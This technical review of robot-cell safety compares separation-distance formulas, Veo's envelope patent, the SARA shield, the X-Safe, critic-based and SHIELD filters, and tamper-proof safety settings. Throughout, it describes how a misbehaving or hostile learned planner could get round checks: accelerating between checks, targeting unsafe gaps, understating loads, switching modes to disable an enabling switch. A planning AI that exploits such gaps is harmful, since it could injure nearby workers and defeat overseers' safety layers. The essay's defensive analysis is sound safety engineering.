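The separation distances used so far assume that the arm moves at its speed limit straight toward a person who is walking straight toward it. This is rare in practice, because the arm is often slower or busy at the far side of the cell, and most people nearby are going somewhere else. A protective zone sized for what usually happens is smaller, so people enter it less often and the robot stops less. But it relies on an assumption about how the robot or the people move. A safety layer can enforce an assumption about the robot, but nothing can make people move as expected, so a design that relies on how people move needs a second limit for when they move differently.

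### Speed gained before the brakes act

Some monitors keep recalculating the separation distance from the arm's measured speed. At 0.5 m/s the example cell then needs only 0.85 m, compared with 2.22 m at full speed. This assumes that the arm stays at 0.5 m/s throughout the 0.2 s reaction time, but a misbehaving planner can use that time to accelerate. If the arm gains speed at a rate a_p, it reaches u = v + a_p·t_r before the brakes act, and the distance becomes

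R = t_r(v + u)/2 + v_h(t_r + u/a) + u²/(2a) + C

If the arm accelerates as hard as it brakes, at 4 m/s², it reaches 1.3 m/s. The four terms are then 0.18, 0.84, 0.21 and 0.20 m, or 1.43 m in total. More than half of the increase comes from the person's walking, because the faster arm takes longer to stop.

| Arm's measured speed | Distance if it holds that speed | Distance if it accelerates |
|---|---|---|
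| 0 m/s | 0.52 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.85 m | 1.43 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.25 m | 1.93 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.70 m | 2.19 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 2.22 m | 2.22 m |

The last row shows no difference because the table assumes that the arm cannot exceed 2.0 m/s. If the monitor uses a 0.85 m field and the planner accelerates the arm just as a person enters it, the arm makes contact at about 1.1 m/s, after the two have together covered 0.65 m (the field minus its 0.2 m allowance). This can happen without a hostile planner, since a program that slows down for a corner and speeds up afterwards accelerates the arm in the same way every cycle.

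Designers should set a_p to the highest acceleration the motors can produce, but they may have trouble finding that figure. Wartenberg, Schroeder and colleagues (2022), in *Safe operation of machinery using potential occupancy envelopes*, a patent owned by the sensor company Veo Robotics, note that robot makers' stopping curves typically leave out acceleration.

A monitored speed limit removes only some of the extra distance. Suppose the safety layer enforces 0.5 m/s and the brakes act 0.1 s after the arm exceeds it. A planner that accelerates at the worst moment still reaches 0.9 m/s, which requires a 1.10 m field. The 0.85 m field used with enforced slowing is 0.25 m too short. At the 2.0 m/s limit, the same overshoot adds 0.40 m to the required field, unless the motors can't exceed that limit. The designer can cover the overshoot by sizing the field for a speed 0.4 m/s above the monitored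 limit.

### Zones that follow the arm

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* describes an unfenced two-armed robot that the Korean company Neuromeka installed on its own electric-motor line. The robot inserted and soldered cables, producing 108 motors in a little over five hours, while workers came and went with materials. A neural network used data from a laser sensor to estimate which parts of the space around the robot were occupied. The robot slowed to 70% of normal speed if something came near the worktable and stopped if anything entered a fixed zone over it.

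The researchers also simulated a zone that moves with the robot, made up of spheres centred on the arm's links. Each sphere grows with the speed of its link. To measure how much each safety rule slowed production, they recorded the robot and the people around it during the production of ten motors, then replayed the data under each rule. Compared with never slowing or stopping, the simpler fixed zones already in use on the line added 9% to production time and the moving spheres added 11%. Stopping whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table added 23%.

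The formula for the spheres uses the arm's current speed but not its acceleration. With the published settings, each radius is 0.486 m plus 0.1 s times the link's speed. The braking distance is fixed at 5 mm and the stopping time at 10 ms. An arm braking at a constant rate would match both figures if it stopped from 1 m/s at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity. In the 2018 document, Universal Robots says a realistic stop takes up to 300 ms for its smallest arm. With the example cell's brakes and the study's other settings, the sphere around a link moving at 0.5 m/s would need a radius of 0.79 m instead of 0.54 m, and 1.08 m if the planner accelerated the link. The true slowdown from moving zones could therefore be well above 11%.

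The reaction time of 0.1 s is also optimistic, because it equals one cycle of the monitor. If somebody steps in just after a cycle, the monitor may not detect them until the next one, which leaves none of the 0.1 s for the robot to respond.

The monitor also depends on the robot following a familiar path. Neuromeka trained the network on equal shares of simulated and real data. The simulated arm positions were close to those logged during production, and the real data came from less than eight minutes of operation with nobody present. If a planner moves the arm somewhere unusual, the network has to distinguish the robot from a person in a view unlike its training data. It might mistake the robot for a person, which would only cause a needless stop, or it might miss a person. The researchers describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

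Their estimate of how hard the robot could hit someone has the same weakness. They calculated a peak energy of 0.295 J at the tool from the motions the robot actually made, below the 0.49 J they allow for a hand. That peak exceeds the 0.11 J limit for the face, but they consider head contact unlikely because the arm works less than 1.2 m above the floor. A misbehaving planner could raise the arm or move it faster. These figures would bound severity only if a safety-rated monitor enforced limits on both height and speed.

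Larger gains have come from laboratory work. Scalera and colleagues (2022) built a controller that resizes the zones around an arm while it moves, using the robot's dynamics and motor torque limits to plan the quickest possible stop. According to *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, the controller cut total task time by up to 26.5% compared with a similar dynamic method, and by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones based on ISO/TS 15066. Those are best cases from tests that assumed near-perfect tracking of people and used the robot's nominal trajectories.

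Planning the stop from the arm's dynamics gives a more accurate braking distance than using a single pessimistic figure for every posture. But a distance calculated from the current speed will be too short if the planner accelerates the arm before the stop begins, or if the arm has picked up a part heavier than the one in the dynamic model. The 60.8% gain therefore applies to a robot that keeps to its intended motion. To protect against a misbehaving planner, the zones would have to allow for the extra acceleration and load, which would make them larger and reduce the gain.

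### Veo's envelopes and the order of two commands

Veo's patent describes a way to use the robot's expected path while guarding against departures from it. Cameras or other 3D sensors monitor the cell, and software calculates an envelope, the region the arm might occupy during some period. That period can be the time the arm needs to stop or the duration of a whole task.

| Envelope | What it contains | What the planner must do for it to hold |
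|---|---|---|
| Robot | Everywhere the arm could get to in the chosen time | Nothing |
| Task | Everywhere the arm goes during its task | Stay within the task's usual space |
| Current step | Where the program will take the arm next | Follow the program from moment to moment |

The software obtains the task envelope by simulating the task or by recording the arm performing it. A recording is good evidence of where a fixed program will move the arm, but a learned policy may do something on its thousandth run that it never did on the first hundred. In the patent's example of picking parts from an untidy bin, a camera corrects the arm's path each time. One proposed solution is to add a bounded region to the envelope and allow corrections only inside it.

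An envelope becomes a safeguard when the safety layer enforces it. Wartenberg and colleagues suggest setting safety-rated limits on each joint's range, so that the controller stops the arm if it leaves the range of recorded movements. They list possible causes including a robot fault, an incomplete recording, and a program change that needs more space. A hostile planner would trigger the same stop. The zone still has to include the distance the arm travels while stopping.

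The patent also describes a looser check, which reacts when the arm's position deviates from the simulated envelope by more than a threshold, "e.g., 1 meter". In the example cell, an arm at 2.0 m/s travels another 0.9 m before it stops, so it could end up 1.9 m outside its envelope. An integrator who adopted that threshold would have to extend the zone by 1.9 m, which would probably cancel the benefit of the envelope.

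The safety-rated part of an ordinary industrial controller can enforce a speed limit but cannot slow the arm smoothly. Veo's system therefore first commands the part that isn't safety-rated to slow the arm. Once the arm has slowed, the system activates a lower limit in the safety-rated part, usually set slightly above the arm's new speed.

The order of these commands matters because the software calculates the arm's envelope from the limit the safety-rated part is enforcing. The envelope therefore stays large while the arm slows, and it shrinks only when the enforced limit drops. The next table shows this in the example cell, with a person and the arm moving straight toward each other. It uses the half second that Universal Robots allows for a change of limits.

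| Gap | Arm's speed | Enforced limit | Distance required | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.06 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 2.22 m | System requests slower motion |
| 4.34 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 2.22 m | Arm begins to slow |
| 3.27 m | 0.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 2.22 m | System requests the lower limit |
| 2.22 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1.10 m | Lower limit takes effect |

If the planner ignores the first command, the required distance stays at 2.22 m, and the only result is that the arm stops when the person gets that close. If the system shrank the zone as soon as it requested the slowdown, it would be relying on a command the planner can ignore, and the arm could hit the person at full speed. If it waited only until the arm had slowed, the planner could still accelerate the arm again before the speed limit took effect.

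The arrangement also protects people who appear at close range. Someone who comes through a door 2.5 m from the arm skips the approach shown in the table, but the system still requires a separation of 2.22 m and stops the arm in time. Enforced slowing with two fixed fields could not guarantee that. Veo's order loses some production time, however, because to avoid a stop the arm has to begin slowing while the person is still more than 4 m away.

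To speed up again, the system must reverse the order and confirm that the larger distance is clear before it raises the enforced limit. Otherwise, the planner could accelerate while somebody was still too close. The patent's claims require the safety-rated part to enforce the new limit for both increases and reductions in speed.

The patent describes a design but reports no tests of it. The bound depends on the sensors and the software that decides when to shrink the envelope, so both need a safety rating. The patent also allows the control system to run on a general-purpose computer with Windows or Linux, but an integrator running the design on an ordinary PC would lose the guarantee. This option may have little to do with Veo's products, since patents describe many variants in order to claim them.

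Veo's system also draws envelopes around people. The cautious version contains every place a person could reach at the maximum speed the standards assume. A smaller one is based on the direction the person is moving or the places their job normally takes them. The system can raise an alert when an operator leaves the expected area, but it cannot keep them inside it.

### Where people usually walk

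Expected human movement can also help designers choose a protective field without weakening the safety calculation. In the field study from Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, researchers mounted a depth camera in each of two working robot cells at two companies. Software located people in the images, projected their positions onto the floor and mapped where they spent time over several shifts. It also tried to distinguish people working at the cell from passers-by. In both cells, people mostly stayed in a small area in front of the fixture and seldom entered much of the rest.

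In the cell that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes in detail, a comparison of the stops that different fields would have caused led to a smaller protective field, down from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Average productivity across the two cells studied rose by 9% over the test period. The researchers call their results indicative because they come from only two cells. Confidentiality agreements kept them from publishing the full data, so readers can't tell how much of the 9% came from the smaller fields rather than other changes.

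The camera proposes a new field but does not control the robot and is not part of the safety circuit. A safety engineer reviews the proposal, updates the risk assessment and sets up the new field in the usual way. If the camera misses people, the proposal may be poor, but the scanner that stops the robot works as before. The companies required this separation before allowing the camera into a working cell.

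The smaller field must satisfy the same separation formula, with people assumed to walk at 1.6 m/s. The map of where people usually go affects only the number of stops. A person who walks somewhere unexpected therefore gets the same protection as anyone else, provided the arm keeps to the speed set for the smaller field.

The paper calculates this speed cap but does not describe what enforces it. With the example cell's figures, a field of 1.744 m permits 1.54 m/s and one of 1.435 m permits 1.22 m/s, though the arm may not have had to slow down at all if the original field was larger than necessary. If the integrator enters 1.22 m/s as an ordinary program setting, and a year later somebody installs a planner that runs the arm at 2.0 m/s, the arm would make contact at about 1.4 m/s even with the scanner and brakes working perfectly. If a safety-rated monitor were set to the cap, with some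 allowance for overshoot, the new planner would only trip it. The researchers left the robot controller unmodified, so anyone adopting their proposal should check whether the controller already has such a monitor and what limit it enforces.

The cells in the study already slowed the arm gradually as a person approached, in proportion to the distance between a protective and a warning field. If a monitor enforces the cap, safety does not depend on this gradual slowing.

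The recorded traffic may also become outdated when the planner changes. People come to a cell when it runs out of parts, jams or drops something. With a faster planner, the cell needs reloading more often, and with an unreliable one, more people come to fix it. Both change how many stops each possible field would cause, so the field that lost the least time with the old planner may no longer be the best. As long as the cap holds, the only loss is production time. But if the integrator also used the old counts to justify automatic restart or to plan the replacement of worn contactors, those decisions need to be rechecked.

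The researchers found no customers beyond the two companies. Both were reluctant to alter a safety arrangement that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. The researchers therefore recommend choosing the field at the planning stage. That would avoid the second assessment, but the method needs a record of how people move around the cell, which doesn't exist yet. They also warn that a field suited to one cell may not suit another. Starting with a larger temporary field and reviewing it after the first few weeks might be a workable compromise.

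### A second guarantee for unexpected movement

All these distances assume that people move at no more than 1.6 m/s, but an arm that jerks back from a hot surface can move much faster. Pereira and Althoff, in *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance*, recorded 38 people, aged 18 to 49, punching and swinging their arms as fast as they could. The highest elbow acceleration was 676 rad/s². At that rate, a hand 0.4 m from the elbow gains 2.7 m/s in a hundredth of a second. If a robot had to stop before any such movement could reach it, it might hardly be able to work near people.

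Beckert, Pereira and Althoff give two guarantees in *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*. If people move no faster than 1.6 m/s, the robot arm stops before contact. If they move in any other way that the researchers' model of human motion allows, every point on the arm is moving slower than a set speed, v_max, by the time they can touch it.

The software checks these guarantees in short steps. While the arm carries out one step, the software plans the next and adds a failsafe trajectory, a braking motion along the same path. It calculates when the arm would come to rest and when its fastest point would drop below v_max and stay there. It finds the second of these times by working backwards from the end of the stop, because a point on the arm can briefly speed up while the arm is braking. It then calculates where people could be by each time. The arm carries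 out the next step only if the plan passes both checks. Otherwise, it follows the failsafe trajectory that the software has already checked.

The next table shows the resulting distances for the example cell, with v_max set to 0.25 m/s and a person running at 2.5 m/s as the example of unexpected movement. Meeting both guarantees requires the larger of the distances in the second and third columns.

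| Arm's speed | At rest before a walker arrives | Below 0.25 m/s before a runner arrives | At rest before a runner arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.68 m | any distance | 0.91 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.85 m | 0.98 m | 1.14 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 2.22 m | 2.69 m | 2.85 m |

At full speed, allowing contact at 0.25 m/s shrinks the protective zone by only 0.16 m compared with requiring the arm to stop completely before the runner arrives, because the arm spends most of its stopping time slowing to 0.25 m/s. The benefit is greater when the arm is already moving at 0.25 m/s. The second guarantee then holds wherever the person is, so the arm can work 0.68 m from someone without stopping for every possible jerk of a hand.

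These distances include no separate allowance for acceleration because, during each step, the arm follows a motion that the software has already checked, including any acceleration. For an arm holding 0.5 m/s, this keeps the distance for a walker at 0.85 m instead of 1.43 m. But if the planner can also send commands directly to the joints, it can accelerate the arm between checks, and neither guarantee holds.

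v_max determines how severe an unexpected contact can be, and a heavy arm near a wall would need a value well below 0.25 m/s. Beckert and colleagues at least apply the limit to the whole arm, while the standard they cite limits only the tool point. They calculate the speed of the fastest point on every segment, since a person could run into any part of the arm.

The second guarantee also depends on the accuracy of its model of human movement. Pereira and Althoff cite earlier research in which peak elbow acceleration averaged about 800 rad/s² and reached 1,200 rad/s² in a few painful movements. A model based on the 38 volunteers would need a margin to cover such movements. The volunteers' median age was 24, and half did at least three hours of sport a week, so they were probably faster than most factory workers.

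Beckert and colleagues implemented their method on a real robot arm whose paths were programmed in advance, and the software adjusted only how fast the arm moved along them. It used the known shape of the whole path to calculate how hard the arm could brake without exceeding its joint limits. This suits a fixed program, but a learned policy that chooses its path as it goes would first have to produce a complete path. The checks also ran inside the trajectory planner. For the guarantees to hold against a hostile planner, the checker would have to run separately, between the planner and the motors, where the planner could not change or bypass it.

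## Designs whose worst case does not depend on the planner

A checker between the planner and the motors can let an arm work close to people without anyone having to trust the planner. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes one, called SARA shield, that can run beneath a learned policy. It builds on a shield that Thumm and Althoff published in 2022, which stopped the arm before anyone could touch it. The newer version allows contact only when the arm has too little energy to injure the person.

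### One cycle of the shield

SARA shield works much like the checker by Beckert and colleagues, but it doesn't need the whole path in advance. It treats each command from the planner as a destination and works out the motion itself. On the test robot, it went through these steps about every 6 ms:

1. It calculates the intended step, which is the next 6 ms of motion towards the destination.
2. It appends a failsafe trajectory to that step.
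3. It calculates everywhere each part of the arm could be during this combined motion, and everywhere each part of a person's body could be, moving at up to 1.6 m/s. Both calculations allow for measurement errors and delays.
4. If no contact is possible, or any possible contact is gentle enough, the arm carries out the intended step.
5. Otherwise, the arm follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed the check.

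The third step is called reachability analysis. The exact regions are generally impossible to compute, so the shield uses simpler, larger regions that are certain to contain them. A region that is too large can cause an unnecessary stop but not a missed contact.

Checking the arm's actual path saves space. The example cell's 2.22 m separation distance at full speed assumes that the arm is heading straight for the person. If it is swinging past them instead, the shield can calculate where the arm will be until it comes to rest 0.7 s later, so it only has to allow for the 1.12 m the person can walk in that time, plus the usual 0.2 m. The arm can therefore swing past at full speed if its path stays 1.32 m from the person. A planner can't exploit this by turning the arm towards them, because the turn would be a new intended step and would have to pass its own check.

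### Why it holds for any planner

The guarantee depends on an induction argument that the arm starts every cycle with a checked failsafe trajectory from its current position and speed.

This is true in the first cycle, because the arm starts at rest and can stay there. Suppose it is true at the start of some cycle. If the new plan passes the check, the arm carries out the intended step and ends up where the new failsafe trajectory begins. If the plan fails the check, the arm follows the old failsafe trajectory for one cycle, and the rest of that trajectory is still available. In both cases the claim is true at the start of the next cycle, so it is true for every cycle.

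In this argument, the planner only supplies plans to check. It can make the arm stop constantly, but it can't remove the failsafe trajectory. The previous check stays valid while the arm brakes because it covered everywhere people could get to before the arm was at rest. A calculation that finishes late can count as a failed check. In the tests, the calculation took 0.41 ms on average.

The guarantee holds only if a stopped arm is safe, the arm can follow the failsafe trajectory, and the planner has no other route to the motors. The motors do the braking, as in a category 2 stop, so a drive fault can break the guarantee even though a bad command can't.

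### Trapped hands and free hands

The 2022 shield made the arm stop or slow down a lot whenever someone worked right beside it. SARA shield recovers much of the lost speed by limiting the arm's kinetic energy at contact instead of requiring the arm to be at rest.

The acceptable energy depends on whether the person can move away, especially with sharp tools. The next table gives the energy limits that Thumm and colleagues use for a hand and the highest speed each one allows, v = √(2T/m), where T is the energy limit and m is the effective mass. The speeds assume an effective mass of 4.26 kg, which they calculated for their arm in one of the tests.

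| Shape of the tool | Hand trapped | Hand free to move |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J, 0.48 m/s | 0.49 J, 0.48 m/s |
| Wedge | 0.05 J, 0.15 m/s | 2.0 J, 0.97 m/s |
| Edge | 0.02 J, 0.10 m/s | 0.375 J, 0.42 m/s |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 J, 0.23 m/s | 0.9 J, 0.65 m/s |

A free hand has a higher limit for a wedge than for a blunt surface, but the columns cover different kinds of harm. The blunt limits come from ISO and seem to reflect the onset of pain, while the others come from experiments on skin damage that used animal dewclaws in place of human hands. A contact within the wedge limit could therefore still hurt.

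To use the higher limits, the shield has to prove that the arm can't trap anyone. It rules out trapping if the person can't be touching a wall, a table or another part of the arm, if the gap between the arm and that surface stays wider than the body part, or if every point on that part of the arm is moving away from the surface. Checking only the nearest point isn't enough, because a turning arm can move its nearest corner away from a table while another corner comes down on it. Two hands on top of each other can fill a gap that is too wide for one, so the shield also checks body parts in combination, adding their thicknesses and applying the lower of their limits.

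The energy calculation uses the arm's actual posture, which the simple ISO/TS 15066 model leaves out. It includes the motion of every joint between the base and the part that might touch someone. A planner that folds or stretches the arm therefore changes the arm's speed limit but not its energy limit.

### Tests of the shield

Six people did five tasks within reach of a Schunk LWA 4P arm: stacking blocks, building towers, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling parts of a modular robot. Each task lasted three minutes, and the arm stood still while a motion-capture system recorded the person. Thumm and colleagues then used the same 30 recordings to test each safety method in simulation, with the arm moving between two points on the table. They measured how far the arm got along its trajectory, compared with an arm that ignored people.

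| Method | Progress with a blunt tool |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| 2022 shield, with no contact while moving | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming people stand still | 83.4% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

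The 2022 shield achieved almost nine times as much as the fixed stop zone without letting a moving arm touch anyone. The gain came from better sensing and from checking the arm's actual motion, neither of which requires trusting the planner. The stop zone scored low partly because the tasks kept people inside it nearly all the time. On an aisle with occasional passers-by, the difference would be much smaller.

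The benefit of distinguishing trapped from free contact is less clear than it appears from the table. For blunt tools, the published limits are the same in both cases, so the two versions of SARA shield should have scored the same, but their scores differed by ten points. The simulation may have used limits other than the published ones, or the two versions may have differed in some other way. With sharp tools, where the distinction should matter, the scores were 82.3% and 92.5%.

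The people were recorded without a moving robot to react to, so the researchers also ran the two shields on the real arm while a user did the tasks beside it. SARA shield reached 93.7% of the unshielded progress and the 2022 shield reached 55.9%, both close to the simulated results.

The researchers tested the energy limits in two ways. First, they drove the arm into a force-measuring device that imitated five body parts, using four tool shapes and five collisions for each combination. None of the 100 collisions exceeded its force limit. Then they hit a pendulum 145 times, varying its weight and the energy limit, and used the height of its swing to calculate the energy it received. That energy was always below the limit. In both tests, the researchers gave the shield the body part's position. The results are good evidence that the arm slows down enough when the shield has a person's position,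 but they don't show how well it works with imperfect sensing.

### Loads, tools and surfaces that the shield doesn't know about

SARA shield's guarantee holds for any sequence of destinations, but a planner also decides what the arm picks up and where it puts things down. If the shield's model of the arm has a blunt gripper and the planner has the arm pick up a sheet-metal part, the energy limit for a trapped hand stays at 0.49 J when it should be 0.02 J for an edge. An undeclared 5 kg part would more than double the kinetic energy of an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kg moving at the same speed.

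The shield's map of surfaces that could trap someone is also fixed, so it doesn't include the new surface created when a planner sets down a heavy crate beside a worker. The version that treats every contact as trapping avoids this problem, but it performed ten percentage points worse in the simulation. For tools and loads, the designer can enter the sharpest and heaviest object in the cell, or have a sensor in the safety layer identify what the arm is holding.

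The energy limit assumes that people don't add to the impact by moving into the arm. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 0.48 m/s meets it at 2.08 m/s, more than four times the speed used in the energy check. Reachability analysis accounts for where the hand could be, but not for the energy its motion adds to the impact.

The shield does not limit how often contact happens. A hostile planner could repeatedly tap someone at just under the permitted energy. Each contact would stay within the severity bound, but contact could happen as often as the arm could physically make it. A counter in the safety layer that locked the arm after a few contacts would fix this, much as a stop counter limits automatic restarts.

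Sensing is probably the hardest part to transfer to a factory. The experiments used motion capture, and Thumm and colleagues name laser scanners and depth cameras as alternatives. They call the method certifiable, but certifying it would require safety-rated cameras and computers as well as sound mathematics. If a camera misses somebody entirely, the shield has no region to check for that person and lets the arm pass at full speed.

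### Limits on stopping time, distance, speed and force

A simpler design that also works with any planner combines the Universal Robots limits on speed, stopping time and stopping distance, which have tolerances of 50 mm/s, 50 ms and 40 mm. The company rates each safety function at fewer than 1.8 dangerous failures per ten million hours.

Together, these limits replace every part of the separation formula that depends on the planner. If t_s is the scanner's response time, v the speed limit, T the stopping-time limit and D the stopping-distance limit, the formula becomes

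R = (v + 0.05)·t_s + v_h(t_s + T + 0.05) + (D + 0.04) + C

with distances in metres and times in seconds. In the example cell, suppose the scanner accounts for 0.1 s of the 0.2 s reaction time. From 2.0 m/s, the arm then needs 0.6 s and 0.70 m to stop after the signal arrives, so those are the limits to enter.

| Term | What fixes it | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Arm moves before the stop signal arrives | Speed limit | 0.21 m |
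| Person walks until the arm is at rest | Stopping-time limit | 1.20 m |
| Arm moves after the signal arrives | Stopping-distance limit | 0.74 m |
| Allowance, C | Sensor and body measurements | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 2.35 m |

The tolerances add about 12 cm to the original 2.22 m, but the designer no longer has to find the worst posture the planner could choose. Suppose the brakes can slow the arm at only 2 m/s² instead of 4 when it is stretched out and holding a heavy part. The arm would stop too late if there were no stopping limits. Under those limits, the safety system holds the arm to 1.0 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop within 0.6 s, so a bad posture slows the arm without changing the protective distance.

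The limits also protect against a planner that accelerates just before a stop. The safety system continuously monitors the arm's ability to stop, so the arm must be within the limits at all times, including when the signal arrives. If there is only room for a 1.5 m zone, the integrator can lower the speed limit to 1.15 m/s and the stopping limits to match.

Universal Robots states that users of the stopping-time and stopping-distance limits don't need to check stopping performance periodically. The system presumably predicts the stop from a model of the arm and its load, so it still needs the correct load.

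Force limits help with trapping, but less with the first impact. Thumm and colleagues cite measurements showing that a robot that stops after detecting contact reacts too slowly to reduce the initial peak force much. Universal Robots recommends its separate momentum limit for such impacts.

The force limit's tolerance of 25 N is also large for sharp tools. Thumm and colleagues convert energy limits to forces with F = √(2KT), where K is the stiffness of the body part and T is the energy limit. For an edge pressing on a trapped person's chest, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a limit of 0.02 J give a maximum acceptable force of 32 N, and the tolerance is most of that. For a blunt tool, the chest limit is 1.6 J, or 283 N, so the tolerance matters much less.

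These limits protect people only when combined with a scanner or with speeds low enough for safe contact. They recover less production time than SARA shield because they don't use the arm's path or the person's posture. But they are already safety-rated, and an integrator can calculate their effect by hand.

### A guarantee that assumes random actions

Many filters for learned policies now come with a guarantee of safety with high probability. Such a guarantee can be useful but may not hold for a different planner, depending on what the probability refers to.

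*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, June 2026) uses random sampling to find safe movements. Its filter takes the arm's current joint angles and tests 1,024 nearby combinations in a physics simulator. It then draws a region around the current position that leaves out the collisions it found, and repeats this until a statistical test passes. The test is meant to show with 99.5% confidence that at most 2% of the region's volume contains collisions. By the paper's formula, that confidence needs about 2,100 samples. If the policy requests a movement that might leave the region, the filter shortens the movement but keeps its direction. If the test hasn't passed after 12 rounds, the filter moves the arm towards the middle of the region.

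In a simulated task with a Franka arm picking a can out of a cluttered bin, the policy alone succeeded in 73.3% of episodes, but the arm was in collision for 31.3% of time steps. With X-Safe, the policy succeeded in 66.4% of episodes, and collisions fell to 0.04% of time steps according to the results table or 0.02% according to the text. An earlier filter called RAIL, which uses reachability analysis with a simplified model of the arm, allowed collisions in 0.8% of time steps, and the policy succeeded in 53.2% of episodes. On a real xArm7, X-Safe prevented all collisions in 25 runs, whereas the same policy without it hit an obstacle every time.

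These are strong results for the policies tested, but the probability doesn't hold for every planner. Beaudin and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the policy picks actions uniformly from the safe region. If 2% of that region is actually unsafe, a planner that picks at random will hit something at most 2% of the time, but a hostile planner that knows where the unsafe part is can pick it every time. An erratic planner might too, if a fault keeps pushing the arm in the same direction.

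The filter partly protects against this by taking extra samples around the requested movement. In a demonstration where a person deliberately steered the arm at obstacles, it kept the arm away from them. But a person with a joystick and a view of the scene is a much weaker attacker than software that searches for gaps between the samples. X-Safe also treats its surroundings as nearly stationary and leaves moving obstacles, such as people, to future work.

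### A safety critic trained with its policy

The filter that Ju, Peters and Arenz describe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (October 2026) depends more heavily on the planner. They trained a neural network, the safety critic, to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would fall within the next half second or so. When the predicted risk of a fall rises, the filter changes the robot's action slightly in the direction that lowers that risk. The policy learns alongside the critic and gets a penalty for actions that the filter corrects.

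Training the filter and planner together makes the filter less disruptive. When its actions were randomly disturbed, the filtered robot stayed upright much more often than one without a filter, and did better than one with an older kind of learned filter. This is an improvement for a robot whose planner stays the same.

The critic learned from situations its own policy reached. A different planner will reach others, which the critic may misjudge. The researchers tested a milder change by training the critic on flat ground and testing it on uneven ground. The share of unsafe episodes it classified as safe rose from 8.0% to 17.6%, even though they counted only predictions in the last five steps. A new planner could cause a larger or smaller increase, and the method sets no limit on it.

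The filter also relaxes its constraint when the critic is uncertain, which is likely with an unfamiliar planner. A safety layer should do the opposite, although the effect is usually slight with the published settings. A hostile planner could also search for states where the critic is confidently wrong. Ju and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, and falling over was the only danger in their tests, so the critic is better seen as a way to make a good policy more reliable.

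### Six minutes of walking data

In *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), a path planner or a person with a joystick commands a humanoid robot's walking speed and direction. A filter adjusts the command to keep the robot away from obstacles, then passes it to the walking controller, which turns it into steps. The robot never follows its commands exactly, so the researchers recorded about six minutes of walking and trained a model to predict the errors. They calculate an upper limit on the chance of a collision over the next few time steps, using these predictions and an inequality that limits how quickly random errors can add up.

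In this design, changing the planner matters less than changing the walking controller. The model describes how the robot follows commands, and the filter checks every command, regardless of its source. In outdoor tests, a user steered a Unitree G1 directly at people and the robot avoided them. Yang and colleagues don't report how many such trials they ran. They collected new data for each of the two walking controllers they used, which suggests that they don't expect the model to transfer between controllers.

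A planner can still put the robot in conditions the recordings don't cover. The calculation uses the largest spread of errors seen during the recordings, and a planner that reverses direction several times a second could cause larger errors. For the guarantee to hold for every planner, the recordings would have to include the worst commands the interface allows, or a separate layer would have to reject commands unlike the recorded ones. The proof also covers only one obstacle at a time, although the robot avoided several in practice.

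The probability also adds up over time. Each limit in the simulation covered 0.1 s, and the limits for a longer run are added together. A chance of one in a million per window would come to 3.6% in an hour. Meeting performance level d's target of one dangerous failure in a million hours would require a limit of about 3 in 100 billion per window, and six minutes of data provides almost no evidence about events that rare.

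### When a stopped robot isn't safe

All the planner-independent designs so far bring the arm to rest. This is usually safe for an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, and it falls if a safety layer cuts its power. The G1 is 1.32 m tall and weighs about 40 kg. If its centre of mass is halfway up, a fall releases about 260 J, compared with the 1.6 J that Thumm and colleagues allow for a blunt blow to the chest. Only some of that energy would go into a person underneath, but even a small part would exceed the limit.

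SHIELD changes the walking command and leaves the balancing controller running. This is sensible for a humanoid, but it means the robot depends on that controller to stay safe. The induction argument needs a state that the robot can always reach and then remain in. For a humanoid, this might be a crouch or a seated position that needs no power, and the safety layer would have to get the robot there without help from the planner. In a crowd, the robot may not have enough clear space to sit down.

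Stopping can also be wrong when the arm has already trapped someone, because an arm that holds its position can keep pressing. SARA shield limits the first impact but needs a further reaction to relieve the pressure. In the force tests, a sensor on the tool detected contact and the arm reacted within 100 ms.

When a Universal Robots arm stops because of its force limit, it backs off to where it was before it exceeded the limit. The ordinary controller performs this movement, which the company states is not part of the safety function. A misbehaving planner or a controller fault might therefore leave a person trapped. A cell where this could happen needs a way for people to push the arm away by hand, or a safety-rated retreat. A retreat needs its own check, since somebody may be behind the arm.

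### Who can change the safety settings

A planner-independent bound also requires that the planner can't change the settings the bound depends on. These include speed and force limits and, less obviously, the weight of the load. Robot programs often declare the weight of each part they pick up. If the safety layer relies on that figure, the planner can make the loaded arm appear lighter than it is. Permanently setting the load to the heaviest possible weight is slower but safer.

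Changing the operating mode can also disable a safeguard. Universal Robots recommends an external mode switch for robots with an enabling switch. Without the external switch, the user interface determines the mode, and the enabling switch has no effect in automatic mode. Software that could operate the interface might therefore switch to automatic mode and remove the enabling switch's protection from someone teaching the arm by hand.

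Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the EU's Machinery Directive from January 2027, requires control systems to prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. Safety functions must stay within limits that the manufacturer defined in its risk assessment, and a machine whose behaviour evolves must keep to its defined task and movement space. If a safety function uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", an independent body must assess it.

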